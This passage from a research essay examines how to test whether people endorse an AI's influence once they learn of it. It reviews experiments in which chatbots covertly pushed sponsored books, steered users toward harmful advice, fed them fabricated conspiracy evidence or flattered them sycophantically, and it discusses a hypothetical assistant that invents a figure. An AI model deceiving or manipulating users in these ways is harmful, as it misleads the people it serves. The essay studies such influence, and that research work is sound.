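| Are you glad that the assistant changed your mind? | Ben approves of the outcome, the method or both. |
| Is it acceptable to you that the assistant used an invented figure to change your mind? | Ben approves of the method, at least this part of it. |
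| Is it acceptable for AI systems to use invented figures to change people's minds? | Ben approves of a general practice. |
| Would you have agreed to this beforehand? | Ben thinks he would have consented. |

The third and fourth questions are easy to confuse. Ben might not mind being influenced this way himself but still think AI systems shouldn't do it to people, perhaps because his father believes everything he reads. He would answer "yes" to the question about himself and "no" to the general one. The test gives Ben authority over how others may influence him, so it depends on his answer about himself.

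The third question also assumes that the figure changed his mind. If Ben thinks he was persuaded by what was said about his children, he can't answer it accurately. Writing "to try to change your mind" avoids this problem, but then he is judging only the attempt, and he may object less to one he believes failed. The researcher can first ask whether he thinks the figure affected him. The word "accept" is also ambiguous, since a participant who ticks "I accept that the assistant used an invented figure" may only be acknowledging that it happened.

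Asking about one tactic also gives little evidence of what a person thinks of the others. Ben could forgive the invented figure but dislike the use of his children, or the reverse. One solution is to ask about each tactic and then about all of them together: "Taking everything together, is the way the assistant tried to persuade you acceptable to you?"

### When to keep a belief after learning its cause

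The debriefing also complicates outcome endorsement, because it may give Ben a reason to change his mind about seat belts. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of irrelevant influences. An irrelevant influence, such as the town where someone grew up, affects a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true.

Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubts that learning the cause of a belief can do much by itself to undermine it. If the person has good reasons for the belief, learning how they arrived at it doesn't remove those reasons. If they discover that they don't have good reasons, the lack of reasons undermines the belief, and learning the cause only led them to notice it.

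In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova (2018) argues that evidence of such an influence should worry people when it is also evidence that they are wrong. She holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it is mistaken. To judge this independently, they have to set aside the belief and the reasoning that led to it. So Ben can't dismiss the debriefing by arguing that seat belts obviously save lives in the back and that the assistant must therefore have led him to the truth. A stricter principle would require people to give up any belief they couldn't independently show to be reliable. Vavova rejects it because it would leave people with very few beliefs.

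Unlike a hometown, the fabricated figure was something Ben took as evidence. How he should respond when he learns it was made up depends on what else he knows, as a calculation shows. Suppose his ratings are probabilities, so he began by giving the statement about seat belts a 40% chance of being true. He thought the crash review was six times as likely to find such a figure if the statement was true as if it was false. The figure therefore raised his odds from 2:3 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

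- If he learns only that the assistant would have made up the figure whether or not the statement was true, the figure tells him nothing. He should return to 40%, but he has no reason to go lower.
- If the researcher then shows him real crash data that are nine times as likely if the statement is true, he should go to about 86%. He now has an independent reason to keep the belief.
- If he learns instead that the researchers gave the assistant only false statements to defend, he has good reason to think that he is mistaken. He should go well below 40%.

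So, as with Ana, asking Ben to rate the belief again can't replace asking him about the method. The debriefing may give him reason to lower his rating even if he found the whole thing funny.

The researcher has to correct Ben's false beliefs before he leaves, and the true crash data are part of the correction. But if Ben sees the data before he answers, he knows that the assistant led him to the truth, and he may judge the invented figure more kindly. A researcher could randomly assign half the participants to see the data before the question about the method and half to see them immediately after. If those who see the data first approve of the method more often, some of what looks like means endorsement depends on the outcome. People may be entitled to judge a method partly by its results, but the study should tell readers when participants have done so.

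### How people answer

Most researchers would use a rating, for example from 1 ("completely unacceptable to me") to 7 ("completely acceptable to me"). Ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare between groups, but an average can hide sharp disagreement about the method. If 50 people choose 1 and 50 choose 7, the average is 4, the same as if all 100 had chosen 4. A single 4 is also ambiguous, because the person may have mixed feelings or may not care, so it helps to offer "I have no opinion on this" as a separate answer.

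Free-text answers show what people are judging. When asked "What, if anything, bothers you about how the assistant tried to persuade you?", Ben might write about his children and not mention the figure. Without "if anything", the question would imply that something should bother him. But someone has to sort the answers into categories, and an answer like "Clever, I'll give you that" could be approval or resentment, so the sorting can bring back the disagreements between coders that the test was meant to avoid.

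A researcher can also ask about the future: "Would you want an assistant to persuade you in this way again if it had good reason to think you were wrong about a safety risk?" This makes the question more concrete, because Ben has to imagine living with the method, but a refusal is hard to interpret. He may object to invented figures, or he may think they won't work on him again now that he checks them. People might also accept one invented figure as part of an experiment but not want a lifetime of them, so someone can refuse future persuasion of this kind and still endorse the past instance.

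Some researchers prefer a choice involving money to a stated opinion. Ben might have a second conversation to complete and a £2 bonus. He can talk to the same assistant, or pay 50p to talk to one that uses only figures with a source he can check. If he pays, he probably dislikes the first assistant's method, but if he doesn't, he may approve of it or may just want the 50p more. Varying the price between participants helps, because a choice that people still make at £1.50 is unlikely to be about a small amount of money. The choice has to come after the disclosure. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants made donations and investments that they believed involved their own bonus money, but they did so before the debriefing, so their choices measured how well the persuasion worked.

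The costly choice shows what Ben wants next, which is narrower than a verdict on the method. It is most useful alongside a rating. If many participants rate the method as acceptable and then pay to avoid it, the researcher has reason to doubt the ratings.

### Comparisons and repeat questions

Suppose 45% of participants in Ben's study approve of the method after the debriefing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have approved with no disclosure. To find out, the researcher can randomly assign some participants to answer the question before the debriefing. The question can't mention an invented figure, because these participants haven't been told about one. Both groups could instead be asked, "Is the way the assistant discussed this topic with you acceptable to you?"

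It also helps to have an assistant that pursues the same hidden goal with accurate figures. The results might look like this:

| Assistant | Approve without disclosure | Approve after disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Invented figure | 82% | 45% | 37 points |

In these invented results, disclosure lowers approval by 9 points even when the figures were accurate, presumably because some people dislike the hidden goal. It lowers approval by 37 points when the assistant made up a figure, so the fabrication accounts for roughly 28 of those points. If approval had stayed at 82% in the second row, the researcher would need the comprehension quiz to tell whether people didn't mind or hadn't understood what they read.

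Participants who answer without disclosure still need a debriefing. It is simplest to debrief them as soon as they have answered. The APA code lets researchers wait until data collection ends if they have good reason and take measures to reduce the risk of harm, but waiting could leave people with a false statistic for weeks. That would do little damage if the statistic were about seat belts, but could do a great deal if it were about painkiller doses.

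Who gives the disclosure may also matter. Ben could read the same text from the university, the company that built the assistant, a consumer group or the assistant itself. He may trust the university, suspect the company of playing down the influence, and like the assistant for admitting its tricks. If approval is 45% when the university explains and 65% when the assistant does, at least 20 points of the assistant's result are due to who gave the explanation, since the influence was the same. The quiz should include the question of whether Ben believes the account, because he might approve more readily of an influence he doesn't think happened.

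Finally, reflective endorsement requires time to think, and participants have very little if they are asked at the end of a half-hour study. The researcher can ask again after, say, three weeks, repeating the disclosure because people will have forgotten the details. By then Ben may have told his wife what happened and seen how angry it makes her, or he may have stopped caring. The researcher can also ask whether he has looked anything up or talked to anyone about it, which gives some indication of whether he has thought about it since.

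The delay creates two problems. People who have given an answer may repeat it to be consistent, so some participants should get the disclosure on the first day and the question only after three weeks. Some participants also won't come back. If 300 answer on the first day and 200 return, the researcher should compare the first answers of those 200 with the first answers of the 100 who didn't. An increase in approval from 45% to 55% would mean little if most of the people who dropped out had been angry.

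## What people did once they were told

In three sets of experiments from 2026, researchers told people that an AI system had tried to influence them, then measured for a second time whether they wanted a book they had chosen, how good they thought some advice was, or how strongly they believed a conspiracy theory. None of the teams reports whether people approved of how the AI system had influenced them, so the results are mostly about outcome endorsement. But they do show how much disclosure changes people's responses and how hard that change is to interpret.

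### A book or a dollar

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 e-book readers in the United States choose a Kindle book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, on the understanding that they would receive it afterwards. A fifth of the books each person saw, picked at random, counted as sponsored. There were five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first.
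- Chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Chat persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- Explicit persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the team warned participants that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Subtle persuasion: the chatbot had to push the sponsored book without participants noticing.

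After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. The team had settled on $1 in a pilot, where almost everyone took the cash if the offer was $2. Then came the debriefing, which explained the purpose of the experiment and identified the sponsored books, and participants chose between the book and the dollar again. The second choice determined what they received, so it had real stakes. (The team later found that it couldn't supply the e-books and paid people the price of the book, but nobody knew this while the experiment was running.)

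| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Kept book before debriefing | Kept book after debriefing | Switched to cash | Switched to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 402 | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 | 5 |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Chat persuasion | 404 | 61.1% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| Explicit persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
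| Subtle persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

The chatbot was very effective when it was instructed to persuade. Before the debriefing, people it had swayed were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book rather than trade it for the dollar. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been quick to trade.

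The debriefing lowered the share of people keeping their book by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition and by 3.2 points under chat placement. The 1.2-point drop under search placement was not statistically significant. The team had predicted no change. It calls the drops modest because most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing.

Only about a third of participants had kept their book in the first place, so a drop of five percentage points is a larger share of that group. Under chat persuasion, the number who kept it fell from 152 before the debriefing to 131 afterwards, a net loss of roughly one in seven.

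The net figure combines switches in both directions. Under chat persuasion, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, about one in six, while five who had taken the dollar now wanted the book. Across all five conditions, 97 people switched to cash and 17 switched to the book. Some of the 17 may have been pleased to learn that their book wasn't sponsored. Others may have had second thoughts, as may some of the 97. The experiment had no group that chose twice without a debriefing in between, so it's unknown how many people would have switched anyway.

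### Who could show regret

Most participants could not express disapproval through this choice. 1,296 of the 2,012 had taken the dollar before the debriefing, so those of them who were angry at the chatbot could only take it again.

People who kept the book could also have come to value it less. Someone who valued a novel at $6 before the debriefing and $3 afterwards would keep it both times. Those who switched had probably valued the book at only a little more than a dollar, so the five-point drop could come from a mild loss of enthusiasm among many people or strong resentment among a few.

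The averages also include everyone who had chosen an unsponsored book, which was 157 of 404 people under chat persuasion. Learning from the debriefing that the chatbot had been promoting other books gave them little reason to change their choice.

The published figures on switching don't separate people with sponsored books from the rest. In the extreme case where only people with sponsored books switched, the net loss of 21 keepers under chat persuasion would come from 247 people, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 5.2. Under subtle persuasion, where fewer people chose sponsored books, the drop would be 12.8 points. Under search placement, the net loss of five keepers would come from 90 people, a drop of 5.6 points instead of 1.2.

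On that assumption, much of the apparent difference between search and chat arises because so few searchers had chosen a sponsored book. The real figures must be less extreme, and there were too few switches in the search condition to support a firm conclusion either way. Not everyone who chose a sponsored book had been persuaded to, since about a fifth of participants would have picked one by chance.

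It is also unclear how much people minded the persuasion itself. Under chat placement, the chatbot used no persuasive language, and people could learn from the debriefing only that some books were sponsored and appeared first. Still, 14 of the 122 keepers in that condition gave up their book. The further drop under chat persuasion was two points, which could easily be chance, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

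### Why people who had been warned reacted as much

Participants in the explicit condition knew before they started that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and they could see which ones. Their keep rate still fell by 5.0 points after the debriefing, almost as much as the 5.2-point fall among people who had been told nothing beforehand.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with what the chatbot was saying. After the shopping task, only 40% of the warned participants said they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. The chatbot may have contributed to this by occasionally presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. If participants missed the connection, the debriefing told them something new even though they had technically been informed.

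People may also have reacted to the debriefing's wording, which described the experiment as research on AI-driven manipulation. That is much harsher than a "Sponsored" label, and a participant who had been comfortable with advertising might feel differently once a university called it manipulation. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to reactance, a resistance to feeling manipulated that could bias people's answers to any question asked after a debriefing.

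The warning may also have helped, but too little for the experiment to detect. With about 400 people per condition, the results are consistent with the warning having reduced the drop by about three points. The team ran the explicit condition in February 2026, about three weeks after the chat persuasion condition and with newly recruited participants, so random assignment does not guarantee that the two groups were alike.

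### What keeping the book leaves open

A person who keeps a thriller after the debriefing shows that they prefer it to a dollar. They may still think the chatbot behaved disgracefully. The choice measures outcome endorsement, and only in a limited sense, because people can't easily tell whether they would have preferred a book they passed over.

The chatbot praised sponsored books, but it also described the alternatives flatly and added discouraging caveats to them. Of the tactics they examined, Salvi and colleagues found that discouraging caveats were most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions. These are correlations, since the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation. But if talking down the alternatives changed people's choices, the main harm to a participant was missing a better book that the chatbot had made sound dull, and someone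 content with the book they chose might never learn of it.

Salvi and colleagues describe the debriefing in general terms but don't print its wording, so we can't tell whether it mentioned these tactics. A participant who learned only which books were sponsored would have known that the chatbot had a hidden goal, but little about how it had pursued that goal.

The team asked people about the chatbot itself only before the debriefing. On a five-point scale, participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 under chat persuasion, the same as under chat placement and higher than the 3.85 under search placement. If the team had repeated this question after the debriefing, it could have compared how people felt about the chatbot with how they felt about the book. Participants also had little time to reflect, since half finished the whole study within about 11 minutes.

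### Hearing the same facts earlier or later

The DISARM experiment by Smith and colleagues comes closer to examining the influence itself. Its 488 participants each chose a topic, such as managing money, and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies, and participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic explained and the possible hidden incentive named. The other 250 used the same chatbot without warnings.

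At the end, everyone re-rated their belief about the topic and rated the advice. The researchers then told both groups that they had prompted the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, revealed its hidden incentive, and asked them to rate the advice again. Both groups now knew the central facts, but they still disagreed about the advice.

| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | Told only afterwards: before debriefing | Told only afterwards: after debriefing | Warned during: before debriefing | Warned during: after debriefing |
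|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

After the debriefing, the people told only afterwards still viewed the advice more favorably on all five questions. The differences ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium.

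The debriefing shrank the gap in perceived bias by more than half, from 1.25 points to 0.57. The gap in plans to act on the advice fell only from 1.01 to 0.82, a change too small to distinguish from chance. So people who learned about the manipulation late largely came to agree that the advice was biased, but they remained more willing to follow it than people who had learned earlier.

One possible reason is that first impressions last. These participants had talked for at least seven messages with what seemed to be an ordinary adviser, and had rated its advice only minutes before the debriefing. Some may have adjusted their earlier answers a little instead of reconsidering from scratch.

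The influence itself may also explain the gap. Before the debriefing, the unwarned participants had moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while the warned participants had moved 3.3. Someone who has come to believe a claim will tend to find advice based on it more accurate. If that happened here, the chatbot partly produced the ratings it later received, which would be a serious problem for a test of endorsement. But the researchers did not ask about the belief again after the debriefing, so it's unclear how much of the shift remained.

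The groups may also have been rating different advice. Warned participants could push back, and the chatbot was instructed to back off when they did. Some participants asked it for the other side of the argument, and one demanded "objective advice, not flattery". A chatbot that retreats from its own recommendations may well give less coherent advice, which would justify a lower rating.

The two groups also had somewhat different information, though both knew the central facts. Warned participants could read why a particular sentence might be influencing them, while unwarned participants got the general explanation at the end. Repeated labels may have suggested which answer the researchers expected, especially since the labels described the chatbot as manipulative and left participants little room to decide that its methods were fine.

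Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving a third group an unlabelled conversation and then, in the debriefing, a copy with every tactic marked. If that group's ratings fell to the level of the warned participants' ratings, the missing detail would be the likely cause. If they stayed high, first impressions or the belief shift would become more plausible explanations.

These results don't show which group judged the advice correctly. A chatbot with a harmful goal can still make useful suggestions, and some warned participants may have dismissed good ones along with the bad. The ratings also don't measure whether participants endorsed the means, since someone can call advice biased without minding that it was. Planning to act on the advice is closer to endorsing the outcome, and on that question the unwarned participants' average was only slightly below the middle of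 the scale, even after the debriefing.

### Carrying on after the warning

Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages from the warned participants, who learned about the influence while it was still going on. In 40.5% of the messages, the person continued the conversation or gave a short answer, with no sign of resistance. In 28.4%, they argued with the content, for example by questioning the chatbot's logic or explaining that the advice didn't suit their circumstances. Participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of the messages and ordered it to stop manipulating them in 0.4%.

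The cooperative messages do not establish that participants approved of the chatbot. The count includes messages sent before the notice appeared, and participants had to send at least seven messages to complete the study. Someone who found the chatbot objectionable might have closed the window at home, but had to keep typing to finish the study. Others probably saw no point in complaining to a chatbot about its motives. Some people did object very clearly to its methods. One asked it to "stop pushing the paid apps", and another told it to "go eff yourself".

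People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.28). Resistance may protect people from persuasion, or people who were never going to be persuaded may be more likely to resist.

### When the debriefing argues back

In both experiments, researchers told people about the influence and let them decide what to do. Costello and colleagues went further in their experiments on chatbots that promote conspiracy theories. They told participants that the chatbot had misled them, then had them talk to a second AI model, which rebutted the false claims from the first conversation.

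Before learning this, participants had rated the misleading chatbot's arguments higher than the debunking chatbot's. In the first experiment, they also found it more collaborative, and their trust in generative AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this happened because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the misleading one could agree.

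One participant in the second experiment thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot supplied invented evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% confident and writing about standing up to people in power. After the correction, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

The averages followed the same pattern, but less strongly. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points during the misleading conversation and fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below the start. People in these two experiments were willing to give up a belief once they knew the evidence for it was false.

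It is less clear why people gave up the belief. The researchers measured belief after the whole correction, not between the admission of deception and the rebuttal, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A person might drop the belief because they learned the chatbot had lied, or because the second model convinced them that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. Only the first reason has much to do with how the person regards the influence.

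People who talked only to a debunking chatbot ended 12 or 13 points below their starting belief in both experiments. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot and then received the correction fell much less. Some of the misleading conversation's effect may therefore have survived the correction, even though their average belief ended below its starting point. But the smaller drop could also be because the correction, unlike an ordinary debunking conversation, dealt with the claims the first chatbot had made.

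In an endorsement study, the correction could change how people judge the first chatbot, the same problem as showing Ben the real crash data before he answers. These two experiments don't show whether it did, because people gave all their ratings of the chatbot before the disclosure. Afterwards, they rejected the outcome, but that doesn't show what they thought of the deception.

### Telling people beforehand

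Disclosure can also come before the conversation, when people can still decide how seriously to take the AI system. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, an AI model argued against the theory under eight conditions. In the Overt condition, the researchers told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The comparison group of 333 had the standard conversation, closely modelled on earlier studies that had introduced the AI as neutral.

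The AI still reduced belief when people knew its goal. Instructing it to persuade without factual evidence or arguments weakened the effect substantially. Announcing the goal may also have weakened the effect somewhat. The researchers planned groups large enough to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, and the Overt group ended up slightly smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a smaller reduction.

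Unlike Salvi's unwarned shoppers, these people could prepare to resist, argue harder or discount what the AI told them, and it still changed their minds. The persuasion therefore probably didn't depend on hiding its purpose. But people may still dislike influence they know about, as with nagging, and a participant may continue with a paid study for the money.

The researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen to write a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, and asked the others why they had not been persuaded. Participants who mentioned facts and reasoning tended to show larger reductions in belief. An answer like "it gave me the actual figures" is probably not a complaint, but participants were asked what had persuaded them, not whether they thought it was fair. Someone persuaded by a lie could give the same kind of answer.

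Early disclosure had quite different effects in the other experiments. With the "Sponsored" labels and the advance warning, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that was not significant. DISARM's labels reduced the belief shift by 78%. The shoppers knew that the chatbot favoured certain products, and the conspiracy believers knew the AI's goal, but only the DISARM participants could see which sentence was meant to influence them and how. They had also read that the chatbot might be manipulative, which is a stronger message than that it has a goal.

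We can't conclude from this that explaining tactics protects people but announcing a goal doesn't, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Choosing a novel matters little, the AI in *Just the Facts* was mostly arguing for the truth with evidence, and the DISARM chatbot was arguing for something harmful. People may have had good reason to keep listening in one case and to stop in another.

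### The nearest thing to a question about means

Smith and colleagues included one question that comes close to asking for means endorsement. After revealing the chatbot's hidden incentive, they asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether the incentive was morally wrong, and to explain their answer. They treated the question as exploratory and did not report the results.

Even with the results, the question would only partly test whether participants endorsed the influence. It covers the chatbot's goal but not the flattery or pressure used to pursue it. It also calls for a general moral judgement rather than the participant's view of whether the influence was acceptable to them.

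Before the main experiment, the same team interviewed 12 people in a way that suits the test better. Each person talked to an early version of the chatbot and then reviewed that conversation with a researcher, who asked why they had replied as they did, whether they disagreed with any of the labels, and whether an early message read differently now. One participant said the labels made explicit a feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

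The team used these interviews to improve the interface. The 12 volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and all held or were studying for a university degree, so their answers can't show how people in general judge AI influence. But the method gives people a specific account of what happened to them and some time to consider it, and a researcher could end the same interview by asking whether they found each tactic acceptable. The researcher would first need more neutral wording, since the interface described the chatbot as potentially manipulative before anyone asked the volunteers for their opinion.

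## Rationalization and reactance in people's answers

A researcher who asks people whether a chatbot influenced them acceptably assumes that they know, or can find out, what changed their minds. Decades of psychology experiments suggest that people often don't. This leads to an objection to the test:

1. To endorse the way an influence worked on her, a person has to know what moved her.
2. People often don't know what moved them, and they offer plausible reasons that had little to do with it.
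3. A person who endorses an influence may therefore be approving of something that never happened.

Suppose Ana says after her debriefing that she doesn't mind what the chatbot did, because the surgical figures convinced her. If it was mainly the story of the man who died that persuaded her, she has approved of being persuaded by the figures, and we don't yet know what she thinks of being persuaded by the story. Her answer is a rationalization, because she came up with reasons afterwards for a belief they didn't cause. She isn't lying, and the figures may be good reasons to favour the merger.

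### Wrong guesses about causes

The best-known evidence that people misreport what influenced them comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

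People also credit causes that did nothing. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of related answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who reported an effect ranged from 0% to 244% of the number the pairs had probably influenced, depending on the answer.

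Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer plausible causes for their judgments rather than observing the real ones. Their inferences are right when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. If this is correct, people can judge some of a chatbot's tactics much more easily than others. An invented statistic is a noticeable and plausible cause, so people it moved will probably mention it, as will some people it didn't move. Few people would think to mention that the chatbot described the alternatives dully.

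Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also say that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about self-knowledge are wrong about what introspection should have revealed in the study. For instance, a shopper could be right that she chose the last pair because it seemed softest, and only be unaware of why it seemed softest. Her account of her choice would then be more reliable than sceptics think, but it wouldn't help much with an endorsement question, which would be about what made that pair seem softer.

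### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give reasons that could not have been their reasons for choosing. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

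Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Most of those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, which can't have been why they pointed to the other one. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, though the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

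Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from ordinary ones in emotion, detail or certainty. This suggests that rationalization will be hard to detect in free-text answers. If Ben writes a confident, detailed paragraph about why the assistant's method was fine, his confidence and detail don't show that he has described what happened to him.

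The effect has held up in later experiments. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss swaps when researchers take account of attention, engagement with the task and social effects. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. However, several of these experiments come from the same group at Lund University, and most people care less about jam than about how someone treated them.

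The Lund group has also studied political attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people for their opinions on political issues, secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position, and showed them back as the person's own. The first of their two experiments had 140 participants. Many accepted the altered answers, and when they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes were still closer to the false answers. The shift was larger among people who had given arguments for the altered position. In his dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, which covers studies run close to real elections, Strandberg also identifies this kind of reasoning as an important part of the change.

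The team told participants about the swaps only after the experiment, so the results don't show whether the new attitudes would have lasted once participants knew. They do suggest that asking people to defend a view can strengthen it. In an endorsement study, researchers should therefore ask "Why do you approve?" after the rating, or randomize the order and check whether it matters.

### Impressions that outlast a debriefing

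A debriefing may also fail to remove the false beliefs that a deception created. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked participants to tell genuine suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them false scores. They then told participants that they had fixed the scores in advance, but those given high scores still rated their own performance and ability higher than those given low scores did.

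This is called belief perseverance. One explanation is that people come up with their own reasons for a result, and those reasons remain when the result turns out to be false. Someone with a good score may have decided that she has always been sensitive to other people's moods. Learning that the score was false gives her no particular reason to doubt that.

Suppose Ben's agreement with the statement about seat belts rose from 40 to 80, then fell to 60 after he learned that the crash review never existed. If he has learned nothing else about seat belts, the fabrication is probably still affecting him. A figure he knows is false may then be part of why he says he's glad to hold his new view.

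In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave some participants a longer debriefing that also explained how impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. This longer debriefing generally removed participants' mistaken views of their own ability. An endorsement study could include a similar explanation, worded as neutrally as the rest of the debriefing.

### What people recognize when an AI system influences them

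Three teams in 2026 compared people's opinions of an AI system with its effect on their judgments. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people evaluate four Amazon products as purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then once after each of two sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. Half saw the summary first. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far the rating moved in its direction, and participants ranked the sources by helpfulness.

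People ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. The true gap may be wider. Wang and colleagues also report that in about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had influenced them more. The 27% to 28% figure is consistent with this only if almost nobody who was influenced more by the summary also ranked it higher. If some people did, the summary was the stronger influence in more than 28% of cases.

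On the other hand, the rankings matched the stronger source about two-thirds of the time. The team did not plan this comparison in advance, and participants ranked the sources by helpfulness, not influence. A participant who read the summary first might have changed her rating immediately, then found useful detail in the reviews that supported the new rating. She could reasonably call the reviews more helpful even though they barely changed her rating.

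In *Annie, Are You Okay?* by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), people did notice the influence. The researchers asked 240 people with investment experience to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same evidence with everyone, but for half the participants it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income and household.

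With these personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. People noticed the tailoring, and rated the system's influence on them at 5.20 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.46 without it. But Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in how trustworthy, likeable or correct people thought the system was. They conclude that people can recognize influence without resisting it.

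This result is partly reassuring about the self-knowledge objection, because the group that the system influenced more also felt more influenced. Individual reports seem to have been less accurate. People whose first ranking was further from the system's tended to move further towards it (a correlation of 0.40, partly because people who already agreed had no room to move), but how influenced they felt was hardly related to that starting distance (0.12, not statistically significant).

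It's also unclear whether these people had anything to resist. All three stocks were reasonable investments, and an argument may be better for taking someone's income into account. Some participants might have endorsed the tailoring if anyone had asked. But they didn't know that the system would have defended its assigned ranking however it assessed the evidence. Rahman and colleagues told them this only in the debriefing, after the last rating, so participants had recognized the tailoring but not the assigned ranking when they gave their ratings.

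Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might validate them when they were wrong, and the third added that such validation had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

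The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably changed how much participants thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends.

The study's title is more definite than its results. The stronger labels lowered perceived objectivity by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 and 0.09, but those effects were not significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the belief about being in the right, the confidence intervals for both labels extend to about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. The evidence of no meaningful difference is stronger for the longest label's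 effect on making amends, where the interval stops at 0.09.

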